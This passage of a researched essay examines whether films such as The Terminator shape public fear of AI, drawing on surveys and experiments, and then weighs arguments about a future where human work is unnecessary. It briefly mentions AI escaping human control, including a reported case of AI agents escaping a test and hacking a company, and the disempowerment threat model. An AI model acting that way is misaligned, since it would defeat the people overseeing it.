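Some people reject the comparison because they take the risk seriously. Piper feared that the film makes the risk look ridiculous. In a 2018 interview, Yudkowsky said that everyone in the debate was annoyed with journalists who illustrate every article on the subject with a Terminator. According to Reason's *The Terminator*, Sam Altman made a similar complaint in 2023 about early coverage of OpenAI, though he conceded that the greatest science fiction he knew was about AIs going rogue.

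Others reject it because they think the film exaggerates the risk. Reason, in that 2024 review, says experts consider homicidal AI a remote prospect at best and that the film makes people more frightened than they should be. But in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 5%. The World Economic Forum's *Return of the killer robots*, from 2019, quotes Edward Grefenstette, then a researcher at Facebook, who called AI that escapes human control unrealistic because progress still consisted of narrow skills. His argument is weaker now that a single language model can write, translate and program.

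Yisong Yue, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology, takes a position between these two. In *Apocalypse Delayed*, Curtin quotes him calling many of the ways AI kills people in films "completely ludicrous". He accepts that AI could cause a lot of harm, but expects it to happen in a very different way.

Critics also complain that the film draws attention away from existing harms. The Royal Society lists biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure, which are harder to turn into gripping stories. It also warns that false fears could lead governments to regulate the wrong things or delay useful technology. Reynolds worries that talk of Terminators hides the routine use of AI to process data and choose targets. He argues that the word "Terminator" can also encourage an arms race, because nobody wants to face an enemy with Terminators without having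 some too.

These are reasonable concerns, but attention to one danger doesn't necessarily reduce attention to another. Most Americans in CBS News's poll worried about both misuse and AI acting on its own. To support the complaint, researchers would have to show that the film makes people care less about present harms.

Defenders of the comparison think a flawed first idea is better than none. skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who credits the 1998 films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping win support for work on asteroid defence. But a comet had recently struck Jupiter, which made the danger easier to believe, and Ord doubted that other risks could gain support in the same way. There was also no industry profiting from asteroids that might have opposed the work.

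A better argument for the comparison is that it is honest. If a researcher insists that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines that might kill everyone, listeners will wonder what they have misunderstood. The Royal Society sensibly suggests starting from the familiar story instead, then explaining where it goes wrong. Even an extreme fear can be useful. Some participants in the Society's workshops thought that fear of nuclear disaster had helped make safety part of the nuclear industry's culture.

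### What Cameron says

Cameron has encouraged the comparison himself. BGR's *Avatar Director James Cameron's Prediction About AI Is Terrifying* reports a July 2023 interview in which he joked, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen." He said that companies building AI to gain market share are teaching it greed, and that those building it for defence are teaching it paranoia. He considered military use the biggest danger, because he expected an arms race and feared that computers would fight too fast for people to de-escalate. That fear is closer to Work's worry about speed than to the film's story of an AI that suddenly awakens.

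In a 2024 video, Cameron said that "the Skynet problem" was "an actual thing". WTOP News doubts that he meant the original film as a warning, since the idea reportedly came from a dream he had while feverish. Arnold Schwarzenegger, the film's star, had gone further in 2023, falsely claiming that machines becoming self-aware and taking over had "become a reality".

Despite his worries about AI, Cameron sits on the board of Stability AI, a company that makes image-generating models, and wants to use the technology to make effects-heavy films much more cheaply.

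Andronic (2026), in *James Cameron*, reports that the director raised a more philosophical worry on a podcast hosted by Michael Biehn, who played Reese. Researchers hope to align AI with human values, but Cameron pointed out that people can't agree on what those values are. He compared AI to a child whose parents give it contradictory instructions.

Moral disagreement makes it hard to decide what a well-behaved AI should do about abortion or the distribution of wealth. It doesn't explain how Skynet could come about, because Catholics, Buddhists and atheists nearly all agree that machines shouldn't exterminate humanity. Developers could give an AI a clear instruction not to do so and still fail to build one that follows it.

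## Do films change what people think about AI?

There is little evidence that *The Terminator* affects what people think about AI, although critics and defenders of the comparison with the film both tend to assume it does. People use films to talk about AI, but someone can mention a film without having got their opinion from it. In most surveys, frequent viewers of science fiction are somewhat more favourable to AI than other people, but the tastes that draw them to science fiction may explain the difference. Experiments have not yet shown that films make the general public more afraid of AI.

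### Talking about AI through films

Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who brought up *The Terminator* in an Associated Press interview, described it as a film in which robots "came back and killed everybody". He said people relate to that. But according to the Los Angeles Times, when he described his own fear, he pictured self-driving trucks running day and night along Interstate 35. The film gave him an example everyone would recognise, but it is unlikely to be the source of his main worry, unemployment, because it has nothing to do with that subject.

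A film can also introduce someone to AI without frightening them. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* quotes a focus group member who probably first got the idea of AI "from movies like Arnold Schwarzenegger". This person concluded that AI belonged to a fantasy world.

Few people mention films when asked to describe AI. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 14 mentioned fiction and two named *The Terminator*. Six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because the question contained its title.

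Films may still have influenced people who didn't mention them. A quarter of the descriptions referred to robots, although much AI has no body. Cave and colleagues attribute this partly to the overlap between robotics and AI, and partly to films and other fiction, which often give AI a body. They also asked about the idea that computers might become more powerful than people. Of the respondents, 44% had come across this idea in the media or in conversation, and 45% were mainly concerned about it. However, more had heard that AI might make humans unnecessary in work and relationships, and more were concerned about that. The survey can't show whether films caused either worry, because it didn't assign people to watch or avoid them.

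*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers rated each paragraph for optimism and for particular hopes and fears. *The Terminator* had come out in 1984, but optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

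The newspaper's association of AI with science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s, but the fear of losing control of AI became much more common later, and the share of AI articles that mentioned it more than tripled from its 1980s level. This is evidence against the idea that films were driving the worry, but it is weak because there were only 231 mentions of loss of control in 30 years, and a single worker's vote was enough to count one. Newspaper articles also show what journalists write, which may differ from what their readers think.

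Fast and Horvitz use Skynet and the 2014 film *Ex Machina* to illustrate what they mean by loss of control. Both men are computer scientists, so their choice of examples reflects how useful films are as shorthand and hardly suggests that they learned about AI from them.

### Do viewers hold different views?

Several surveys have found that people who watch more films about hostile machines are less afraid of AI. If these films made people afraid, we would expect the opposite, other things being equal.

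In June 2010, the computer scientist Laurel Riek took a robot that mimicked facial expressions to a screening of *Blade Runner* at Secret Cinema, a London event where people buy tickets without knowing which film they will see. For *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (2011), Riek, Adams and Robinson surveyed 132 people at the event and another 155 online. Participants ticked which of 12 robot films they had seen and answered 11 questions designed to measure negative attitudes towards robots.

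People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes. The correlation was −0.28, so the number of films accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. People who had seen *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *Wall-E*, which all have likeable robots, had slightly warmer attitudes (the correlation for each film was 0.12 or 0.13). Attitudes were not significantly related to having seen *The Terminator* or any of the other films with menacing robots.

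People who already like robots probably choose to watch more films about them, which could produce these results without any film changing anyone's mind. Riek and colleagues acknowledge that science fiction fans may find it easier to imagine living with robots because they were already interested in technology. The researchers also didn't record how recently or how often anyone had seen a film.

A larger survey with a random sample had a similar result. The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) describes a March 2020 survey of 1,900 American adults. Among frequent viewers of science fiction, 67% thought the country should do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to say that AI would benefit society.

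The same survey found another 12-point difference, between people who used voice assistants such as Siri (63% in favour of developing AI) and people who didn't (51%). A general liking for new technology could explain both differences. It might lead someone to watch *Star Trek*, use a voice assistant and support AI research, even if the programme had no effect on their opinion.

In *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (2016), S. Shyam Sundar, T. Franklin Waddell and Eun Hwa Jung surveyed 379 adults with an average age of 66. Those who could recall more robots from films and other media tended to be less anxious about robots. Participants also had more positive attitudes if the robots they recalled looked human or aroused their sympathy. But this may be because people who already like robots remember more of them, and are more likely to remember the appealing ones.

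*The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Bo, Ma’rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2024) reviewed nine studies and reached the opposite conclusion, that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI. Much of its evidence can't support this. One of the nine studies, Cave and Dihal's classification of hopes and fears, sorted stories and didn't measure anyone's reaction to them. Another compared Chinese and American newspaper articles about a program that plays the board game Go.

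The most relevant result in the review comes from a national American survey by Liang and Lee, published in 2017. People who had seen more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, with a correlation of 0.06. That is statistically significant in a sample of nearly 1,500 people, but exposure to science fiction accounted for less than half of 1% of the variation in fear. Self-selection could also affect this result, since some people enjoy frightening films because the subject already worries them.

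It may matter more whether people believe what they see. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. Those who found the AI in films, series and games realistic more often imagined real AI as an emotional companion or a robot that ends the world than as a rival for jobs or a tool for surveillance. This fits the complaint that films draw attention to dramatic dangers and away from ordinary ones.

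However, the fear could come first, because someone who already thinks that AI might wipe out humanity has good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic. The results also differ for people who use entertainment as a source of information about AI. In Bo and colleagues' summary of the same study, those people were 1.39 times as likely to believe that AI could take their jobs, and 1.39 times as likely to believe that it could conduct surveillance. Learning about AI from entertainment evidently doesn't stop people from thinking of ordinary dangers.

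### What experiments have found

Researchers can avoid self-selection by randomly assigning what people see. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter did something close to this in research described in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting fears that come from films.

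Young and Carpenter first asked half of the sample which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, and then asked about the weapons, so that the stories would be fresh in their minds. The other half got the questions in the opposite order. The researchers also tested whether using the phrase "killer robots" in a question changed the answers. Neither the order nor the phrase had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons didn't depend on whether the campaign's name included "killer robots".

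Devoted fans were an exception. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if the questions about films came first. The order was random, so being reminded of films may have affected their answers, although a result found only in a small subgroup is more likely to be a fluke. The result also doesn't show that films caused the fans' opposition in the first place. It is consistent with the Delaware survey, since people can want more AI research and still oppose autonomous weapons.

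When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical objections. This counts against the idea that films cause public opposition to the weapons, although people don't always know where their opinions come from. The experiment also tested only the effect of reminding people of films by asking about them. Nearly everyone in the sample had presumably seen or heard about killer robots years earlier, and the question could not undo that exposure.

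In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a whole film, either *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his care robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which is about as long but doesn't involve robots. Afterwards, the students who had seen *Robot & Frank* reported a clearer idea of what such robots could do for old people, by one point on a five-point scale, but they weren't significantly more willing to use one. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points, and with so few students, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a third of a point less willing to two-thirds of a point more. The students gave much the same answers about two weeks later.

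Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel the robots fitted their own principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use them. But only the film was assigned at random, so a prior liking for robots could explain both of these relationships. The paper also suggests that understanding a technology better might put some people off, and that a film about dangerous technology might have had a more negative effect.

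In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with articles instead of films. They analysed answers from 815 people in the United States, most of whom read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some read versions that described AI in human terms, for example by referring to how models "think", while others read about the "mechanisms" behind the models. The wording had little or no effect on nearly all the opinions the researchers measured, including whether humans might lose control of AI.

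A separate group of 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The results for loss of control were inconclusive, and those for whether AI would replace human workers were evidence against any substantial change in views.

A single sitting can therefore change some opinions about AI. But the articles presented the danger as real, whereas film viewers know the story is invented. Hou and colleagues also questioned people immediately afterwards, so the change may not have lasted, and some participants may have guessed which answers the researchers expected.

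None of these experiments measured fear of AI after people watched a frightening film about it. Researchers could run a simple test by showing *The Terminator* to a random half of a large group, showing the other half an equally violent film without machines, and questioning both halves again months later. But this would measure the effect of a single film, which is only a small part of what people mean when they blame Hollywood for fear of AI.

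### Decades of stories

People who blame Hollywood usually mean the effect of a lifetime of films. Cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s, holds that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the real world as more like the world on the screen. For instance, they might overestimate how common violent crime is because police dramas are full of it. On this view, someone who grows up with dozens of stories about rebellious machines may come to think rebellion is normal for a machine, even though no single story changed their mind.

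Showing people one film in a laboratory provides little evidence of whether decades of films have changed what people think about AI. The participants already know many stories about AI, so one more may add almost nothing. Comparing frequent and infrequent viewers doesn't solve the problem, because people who never watch science fiction still see the posters and hear the jokes about Skynet. Suppose films have raised the share of people who fear AI by 10 points among everyone, and by one more point among frequent viewers. A survey comparing the two groups would find the one-point difference but not the 10-point increase they share.

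If everyone has absorbed the same culture, the theory is also hard to disprove, because its defenders can explain away any survey that finds no difference. The stories don't all have the same message, either. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* has quite possibly also seen *Wall-E* and *Star Wars*, where the robots are lovable, so decades of viewing could leave people with a mixed picture of machines.

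Viewers also keep fiction and reality partly separate. Appel and colleagues describe research in which people used information from stories, including false information, to answer questions about the real world. They did this less when the story had a fantastic setting rather than an ordinary one. A false claim about medicine in a hospital drama may therefore be more likely to mislead viewers than a false claim about computers made by a time traveler in a science fiction film.

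### Japan's friendlier robots

One way to look for the effects of stories is to compare countries with different ones. People often attribute Japan's supposed comfort with robots to Astro Boy and Doraemon, which they contrast with the West's Terminator. Japan was one of the three least fearful countries in Dong and colleagues' survey, but so was Turkey, where beloved robot characters are unlikely to be the reason.

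Older research casts doubt on whether the Japanese are especially fond of robots. In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots* (2007), Bartneck, Suzuki, Kanda and Nomura surveyed 467 people from seven countries. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. The Americans were the most positive, which gives no support to the idea that American films such as *The Terminator* had turned them against robots. About half of the participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample is weak evidence about whole populations.

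In *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2009), MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho compared staff at an American and a Japanese university. They used questionnaires and tests of how quickly people connect one idea with another. Answers to these tests are harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire. The Japanese staff had much more experience of robots, but both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots and associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans.

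Even if the Japanese were clearly friendlier towards AI, it would be hard to show that stories were the cause. A public that likes robots will buy comics about likeable robots, so attitudes could shape the stories. Japan's ageing population and shortage of workers also give people practical reasons to welcome machines. And audiences in both Japan and America can easily watch both *The Terminator* and *Astro Boy*.

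### Presidents at the cinema

Films might matter more by influencing a few powerful people than by influencing the public. The best-known case is Ronald Reagan, who in June 1983 watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later, he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the highest-ranking American military officer, whether this could really happen. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computer systems.

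*WarGames* probably influenced Reagan, at least by prompting his question, but the answer came from officials who had checked the facts. The film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had been warning about insecure computers since the 1960s, so the film brought an expert's concern to a president who might not have heard it otherwise. Although the computer in the film nearly launches the missiles by itself, Reagan's directive was mainly about keeping intruders out, which was the part of the film that officials could confirm.

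Joe Biden's case is weaker evidence that films change minds. In 2023 he watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is an AI that sinks a submarine, at Camp David. That October he signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty to worry about. But Biden had met the heads of leading AI companies in May, two months before the film came out. He had also seen fake images of himself and heard what voice-cloning software could do. The film might have added to his concern, but his government was already working on AI policy.

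Such anecdotes also mislead about how often films change policy, because presidents watch many films and people rarely write about the ones that had no consequences. Carpenter, in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, notes that researchers have rarely used observation to study how popular culture relates to global policy. She interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attended their main events, which is a better way to learn how films affect politics than collecting stories about presidents.

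### Old films and recent fear

*The Terminator* can't by itself explain why Americans' concern about AI jumped in 2023. Most Americans who worry about AI could have seen the film long before they began to worry, and even its first sequel, *Terminator 2*, was more than 30 years old by that year. The adults under 30 who have become so much more concerned were all born after the sequel came out. These films also can't explain why concern later grew among Democrats and shrank among Republicans, since both groups had the same films to watch.

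ChatGPT is a far more likely cause of the jump in concern than films about dangerous AI. Hollywood released new ones while concern was rising. *M3GAN*, about a murderous robot doll, reached American cinemas in January 2023, and a *Mission: Impossible* film followed in July. But *Ex Machina* and the much more popular *Avengers: Age of Ultron* were both in American cinemas in 2015, and Fast and Horvitz found that optimistic articles about AI still outnumbered pessimistic ones in those years.

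News and entertainment may both have less influence on opinions of AI than people suppose. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans' ideology and choice of media outlets together explained 49% of the variation in their views of climate science. For AI science, they explained about 17% in 2024 and 7% in 2025. The paper covers news outlets and social media, so it isn't direct evidence about films, but it suggests that Americans haven't simply adopted a view of AI from the media they follow.

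Old films could more plausibly contribute to new fears when the news makes their stories seem believable. Someone may regard Skynet as a fantasy for 30 years, then read that real AI agents have escaped from a test and hacked into a company, and think of the film when imagining what might happen next. The people who named 22 July "Skynet Day" evidently made the connection. Young and Carpenter's experiment gives this idea little support, since reminding people of films had no overall effect, but they published it in 2018, when the stories seemed much further from reality. Repeating it now would show whether the same reminder has a stronger effect.

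Films could also have raised concern about AI before Pew began to measure it. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, 37% of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI. Few had used anything like a modern chatbot, so many must have relied on what they had heard, read or watched. If decades of films have had a large effect, it is more likely to be part of that 37% than of the 15-point rise Pew has recorded since. Nobody has worked out how much of the early concern came from films and how much from fears about jobs, privacy and the companies that make AI.

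## Would it be good if human work were no longer needed?

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but that would not necessarily be bad. Many people dislike their jobs, and some economists and philosophers have looked forward to a future without compulsory work. Suppose machines did all the useful work and humans survived. Whether this would be good depends on what people get from work besides money, and on whether they would still have an income.

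### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes (1930) described a disease he called technological unemployment, in which people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He wrote during a worldwide depression but thought this disease would pass. He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within a century. The forecast was less daring than it sounds, because it requires growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year.

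Keynes concluded that the struggle for subsistence might end. He divided human needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever their neighbours have, and these needs can be satisfied. Relative needs are for things that make people feel superior to others, and these may have no limit.

Keynes welcomed this future but thought of it with "dread", because evolution and habit had prepared people to strive and not to enjoy themselves. He pointed to the idle rich, most of whom he thought had failed to find a good way to live, and to wealthy wives who had nervous breakdowns once they no longer had to cook and clean. These were only his impressions of his own social circle. He suggested sharing the remaining work in three-hour shifts, or a fifteen-hour week, to keep people contented.

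Rich countries became several times richer, but the fifteen-hour week never came. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and most of the later productivity gains went to the well-off. Relative needs, which depend on what other people have, may also keep hours long. If everyone works longer to afford a house in the best district, prices there rise and everyone has to keep working the longer hours.

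The failure of Keynes's prediction is weak evidence about AI, though. He expected people to choose shorter hours, and they mostly didn't. If machines could do every job better and more cheaply, employers would make that choice for them, and there wouldn't be even the fifteen hours of necessary work a week that Keynes expected people to share.

### Danaher's case against work

In *Automation and Utopia*, the Irish legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher (2019) argues that people should hasten their own obsolescence at work. He explained why in an interview on Sean Carroll's (2020) podcast, Mindscape. By work, Danaher means using one's skills in return for an economic reward. On this definition, work is a condition under which people do things rather than a particular activity. A woman who grows vegetables for pleasure isn't working, but she would be if she did it for a wage.

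Danaher has five complaints about work. It dominates people's lives and limits their freedom. Technology has helped companies replace secure jobs with short contracts and outsourced labour, which they can now monitor from a distance. Pay and job quality have become more unequal, as the middle of the labour market has shrunk and most displaced workers have moved into more arduous work. Worry about employment also fills people's free time. Danaher repeats another researcher's story of a 12-year-old who took an extra class mainly because it would look good on his CV. Finally, he cites Gallup surveys in which most workers around the world did not feel fully engaged by their jobs.

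Carroll objected that these complaints are mostly about how employers organise work, so reforming jobs might be better than abolishing them. Danaher agreed that work isn't bad in itself, but said conditions were getting worse for most workers. The surveys don't show that people would be better off without jobs, since a bored employee may be more bored, and lonelier, at home.

The complaint about freedom is harder to answer with reforms, because even someone with a good job usually can't afford to leave paid work. But a guaranteed income could solve that without making anyone's labour useless. A nurse with a private income can give up nursing, or carry on because her patients need her. If machines nursed better than any human, she could still give it up, but she could no longer carry on for that reason. Danaher's argument is therefore stronger as a case for making work optional than for making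 it unnecessary.

Hospitals have to be cleaned, and if nobody is forced to take cleaning jobs, a society needs either high wages for cleaners or machines that clean. Automation could free people from jobs that hardly anyone would choose. Boston Review's *After Work* adds that much of the necessary work is unpaid care, such as raising children, which is hard to automate. Parents could therefore be as busy as ever even if paid jobs disappeared.

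### What people would lose besides income

Danaher takes seriously an objection from two philosophers who identified four goods that work gives people besides money: mastery of skills, community, a way to contribute to society, and recognition. He accepts that people might lose all four along with their jobs, but doubts that work is the only way to get them. An amateur choir, for example, can offer skill, company and applause.

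Contributing to other people's lives is harder to replace. A choir gives its audience pleasure, but a plumber who repairs the only toilet in a house does something people would badly miss. If a machine can always make the repair sooner and better, the plumber's help no longer has that importance. People can still matter to each other as particular individuals. A child may want her father to read the bedtime story even though a machine would do the voices better. This kind of contribution could survive full automation, but it depends on having people who care about you, and not everyone has them.

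Danaher thinks automation also threatens five things outside work. It can take away achievement, since people deserve little credit for what machines do for them. It makes the world harder to understand, captures people's attention, and gives others new ways to manipulate them. It could also leave people passively receiving benefits instead of changing things themselves. His example is the Pixar film *Wall-E*, in which robots do everything and humans lie in motorised chairs, eating and watching screens. These people already have everything they need, so a generous income would not solve their problem.

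Danaher considers two ways to avoid this. In the first, which he calls a cyborg utopia, people would merge with machines to remain useful. Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist, already has a device in his skull that turns colours into sounds, and future implants might improve reasoning or memory. But Danaher fears that employers would want enhanced humans, so people would compete for implants as they now compete for qualifications, and the rich would get the best ones. People might also come to depend on the companies that control the technology inside their heads.

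Danaher prefers a virtual utopia, in which people would leave practical problems to machines and pursue activities whose rules they chose themselves. It need not involve headsets or computer simulations. He borrows a broad idea of games from the philosopher Bernard Suits that includes chess, basketball and knitting. Carroll thought that calling all of this "virtual" stretched the word too far. The important difference from working life is that everyone could choose which games to play, or leave one they disliked. Games provide mastery and recognition, and people could invent an unlimited number of them.

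Danaher admits that games have losers and that only one person can be the best at any of them. A more serious problem is that his objection to the cyborg utopia also applies to the virtual one, because someone must own the machines that supply the players' food and electricity, and the owners could change the terms. Danaher set aside the question of how people would make a living to concentrate on meaning. That is reasonable in a thought experiment, but he has therefore shown at most that life without work could be good for people whose livelihood is secure.

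### When effort itself is unnecessary

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort serves no practical purpose. According to Matthew Hammerton's review of the book (2024), Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. He thinks the easier problem is shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the jobs. His answer to it is a leisure culture that would teach people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation.

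Deep redundancy would also affect what people do for themselves. Someone who has lost her job can still exercise to stay fit and study to learn Italian. But in Bostrom's imagined future, tiny robots could condition her muscles while she slept, and a machine could edit the language into her brain. She could still exercise and study, but she wouldn't need to do either to be fit or know Italian.

Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. He thinks intense pleasure and beauty might make up for some loss of meaning, and that AI could set people difficult tasks, which he calls artificial purpose. He also considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life requires producing something of value. On that theory, people in a deep utopia would lack a crucial part of a meaningful life. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and that people would have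 more opportunity for that than they do now.

Hammerton points out that Bostrom doesn't say how to weigh pleasure against meaning, which readers would need to know to decide whether the exchange was worthwhile. People may have good reasons to weigh them differently. A hill walker doesn't mind that a helicopter could reach the summit faster, because she wants to walk. A cancer researcher mostly wants patients to recover, so she should be delighted if a machine finds the cure first, even if she then has no idea what to do with herself. It would be odd for her to want the disease to last longer so that her life could have a purpose.

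### Ashamed of being born

Günther Anders, a German-Jewish philosopher who fled the Nazis, thought machines could humiliate people even while serving them. In *The Obsolescence of the Human* (published in German in 1956 and in English in 2025), he described "Promethean shame". Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* explains this as the shame people feel when they compare themselves with the achievements of modern technology. Akarinohon's *Günther Anders* quotes him as saying that people are embarrassed "that we were born and not manufactured".

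Anders did not expect people to be proud of machines just because people made them. According to a passage by the writer Nicholas Carr, reposted in Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame*, he thought industry designs and makes so much that most people no longer see its products as something they had a part in. This would be even more true of products that AI designed without human help.

In *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, Jason Dawsey (2026) criticises Anders from a socialist point of view for blaming machines and neglecting the capitalists who own them. *Political Theology* illustrates the shame Anders describes with Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times*, in which a worker can't keep up with an assembly line and falls into the machinery. He has to keep up only because his employer demands it. People might find it easier to admire machines if they didn't have to compete with them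 for a living.

Other evidence suggests that people can tolerate being inferior to machines. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and millions of people still enjoy playing each other. In experiments by Granulo and colleagues, people felt that losing a job to a robot threatened their self-worth less than losing it to a person. But those participants were thinking about one job. Nobody has experienced being worse than machines at everything, which might feel different.

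### Evidence from people without work

The best-known study of a community without work was done in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory closed in 1930. The closure left 1,200 workers unemployed, according to Marcus in *Austria*. In *Marienthal* (1933), Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel describe how their team kept files on all 478 families, recorded meals and daily routines, and ran free clinics and courses to win people's trust.

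The villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging and recently acquired more books. The village park, once a source of pride, became overgrown because nobody looked after it. Oeser notes in a summary of the study that 88 of 100 men carried no watch. The researchers classed 69% of families as resigned, 23% as unbroken and 8% as broken or apathetic.

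Marienthal is good evidence that free time doesn't turn into a satisfying life by itself. But the villagers were also very poor and had little hope. In one typical family, seven people lived on relief worth about one schilling a day per adult, with children counted as fractions of an adult. A schilling bought roughly what 40 American cents would have bought in 1971, and the family ate meat once a week, in a horse goulash. Anyone who took casual work while drawing relief could lose the money for a long time, and neighbours anonymously denounced people to the authorities, so the villagers had good reason not to be seen doing anything useful.

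They also took part when someone organised an activity. About 50 women came to a course in pattern design, which was so popular that the researchers extended it. This suggests that some of the apathy came from poverty and having little to do, and might not affect people with a good income and lively clubs.

Lottery winners have the money that the villagers lacked. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish winners' annual earnings fell by only about 1.1% of the prize, so someone who won the equivalent of $100,000 would earn about $1,100 less a year. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) found that large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. But most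 winners kept working, so these results are little evidence about life without work.

Stopping work seems to suit many retired people. In *Does Retirement Improve Health and Life Satisfaction?* (2018), Gorry, Gorry and Slavov compared Americans who had different incentives to retire, to separate the effects of retirement from those of the poor health that often causes it. Retirement improved life satisfaction within four years, and many of the health improvements came later. But retirement may be dangerous for some. In *The Mortality Effects of Retirement* (2018), Fitzpatrick and Moore found that deaths among American men rise by about 2% immediately after they turn 62, when they can first claim Social Security retirement benefits. They found evidence linking the increase to men leaving work and changing how they live.

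Unlike people who would never have a job, pensioners can look back on decades of work, and most people think they have earned their rest. This approval seems to matter a great deal. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) followed unemployed Germans who reached retirement. Their daily lives hardly changed, since they had no job before or after, but they became markedly more satisfied once they counted as retired.

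Recent trials of cash payments come closer to a guaranteed income. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 randomly chosen Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour market by two percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Leisure increased more than any other use of time. In a companion paper on health, the researchers found that recipients felt much less stressed at first, but the improvement didn't last. The payments were temporary and too small to replace most wages, so few recipients had reason to plan a life without work.

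None of these groups had everything that people would have in a comfortable world without work.

| Group | Enough money to live well | Most people around them without jobs | Their labour still in demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marienthal villagers | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Swedish lottery winners | Usually | No | Yes |
| Retired people | Often | Mainly people their age | Sometimes |
| Recipients of $1,000 a month | Not from the payments alone | No | Yes |
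| Everyone, if machines did all the work and people shared the proceeds | Yes | Yes | No |

The second column matters because losing a job while others keep theirs is different from living in a world where nobody needs one. An unemployed man today may feel judged by his neighbours, have nobody to talk to during the day, and see his friends take holidays he can't afford. If everyone were in his position, much of this would disappear. The rise in happiness among the Germans who retired suggests that the judgement alone does considerable harm. Apathy still spread in Marienthal, where nearly everyone was out of work, but the villagers were poor and had grown up believing that a man should have a job.

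The evidence, then, gives no strong reason to expect people with a secure income to be miserable without work. But it can't show that a whole society would do well without work over generations, because none of these studies covers anything like a society where children grow up without expecting anyone to need their skills.

### The loss of bargaining power

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, doubt that the income would be secure. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten the position of those in power by voting or revolting. If AI did all the work, the first reason would disappear.

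Drago and Laine's main comparison is with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar comparison in their account of gradual disempowerment. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and its rulers know that the oil will run out.

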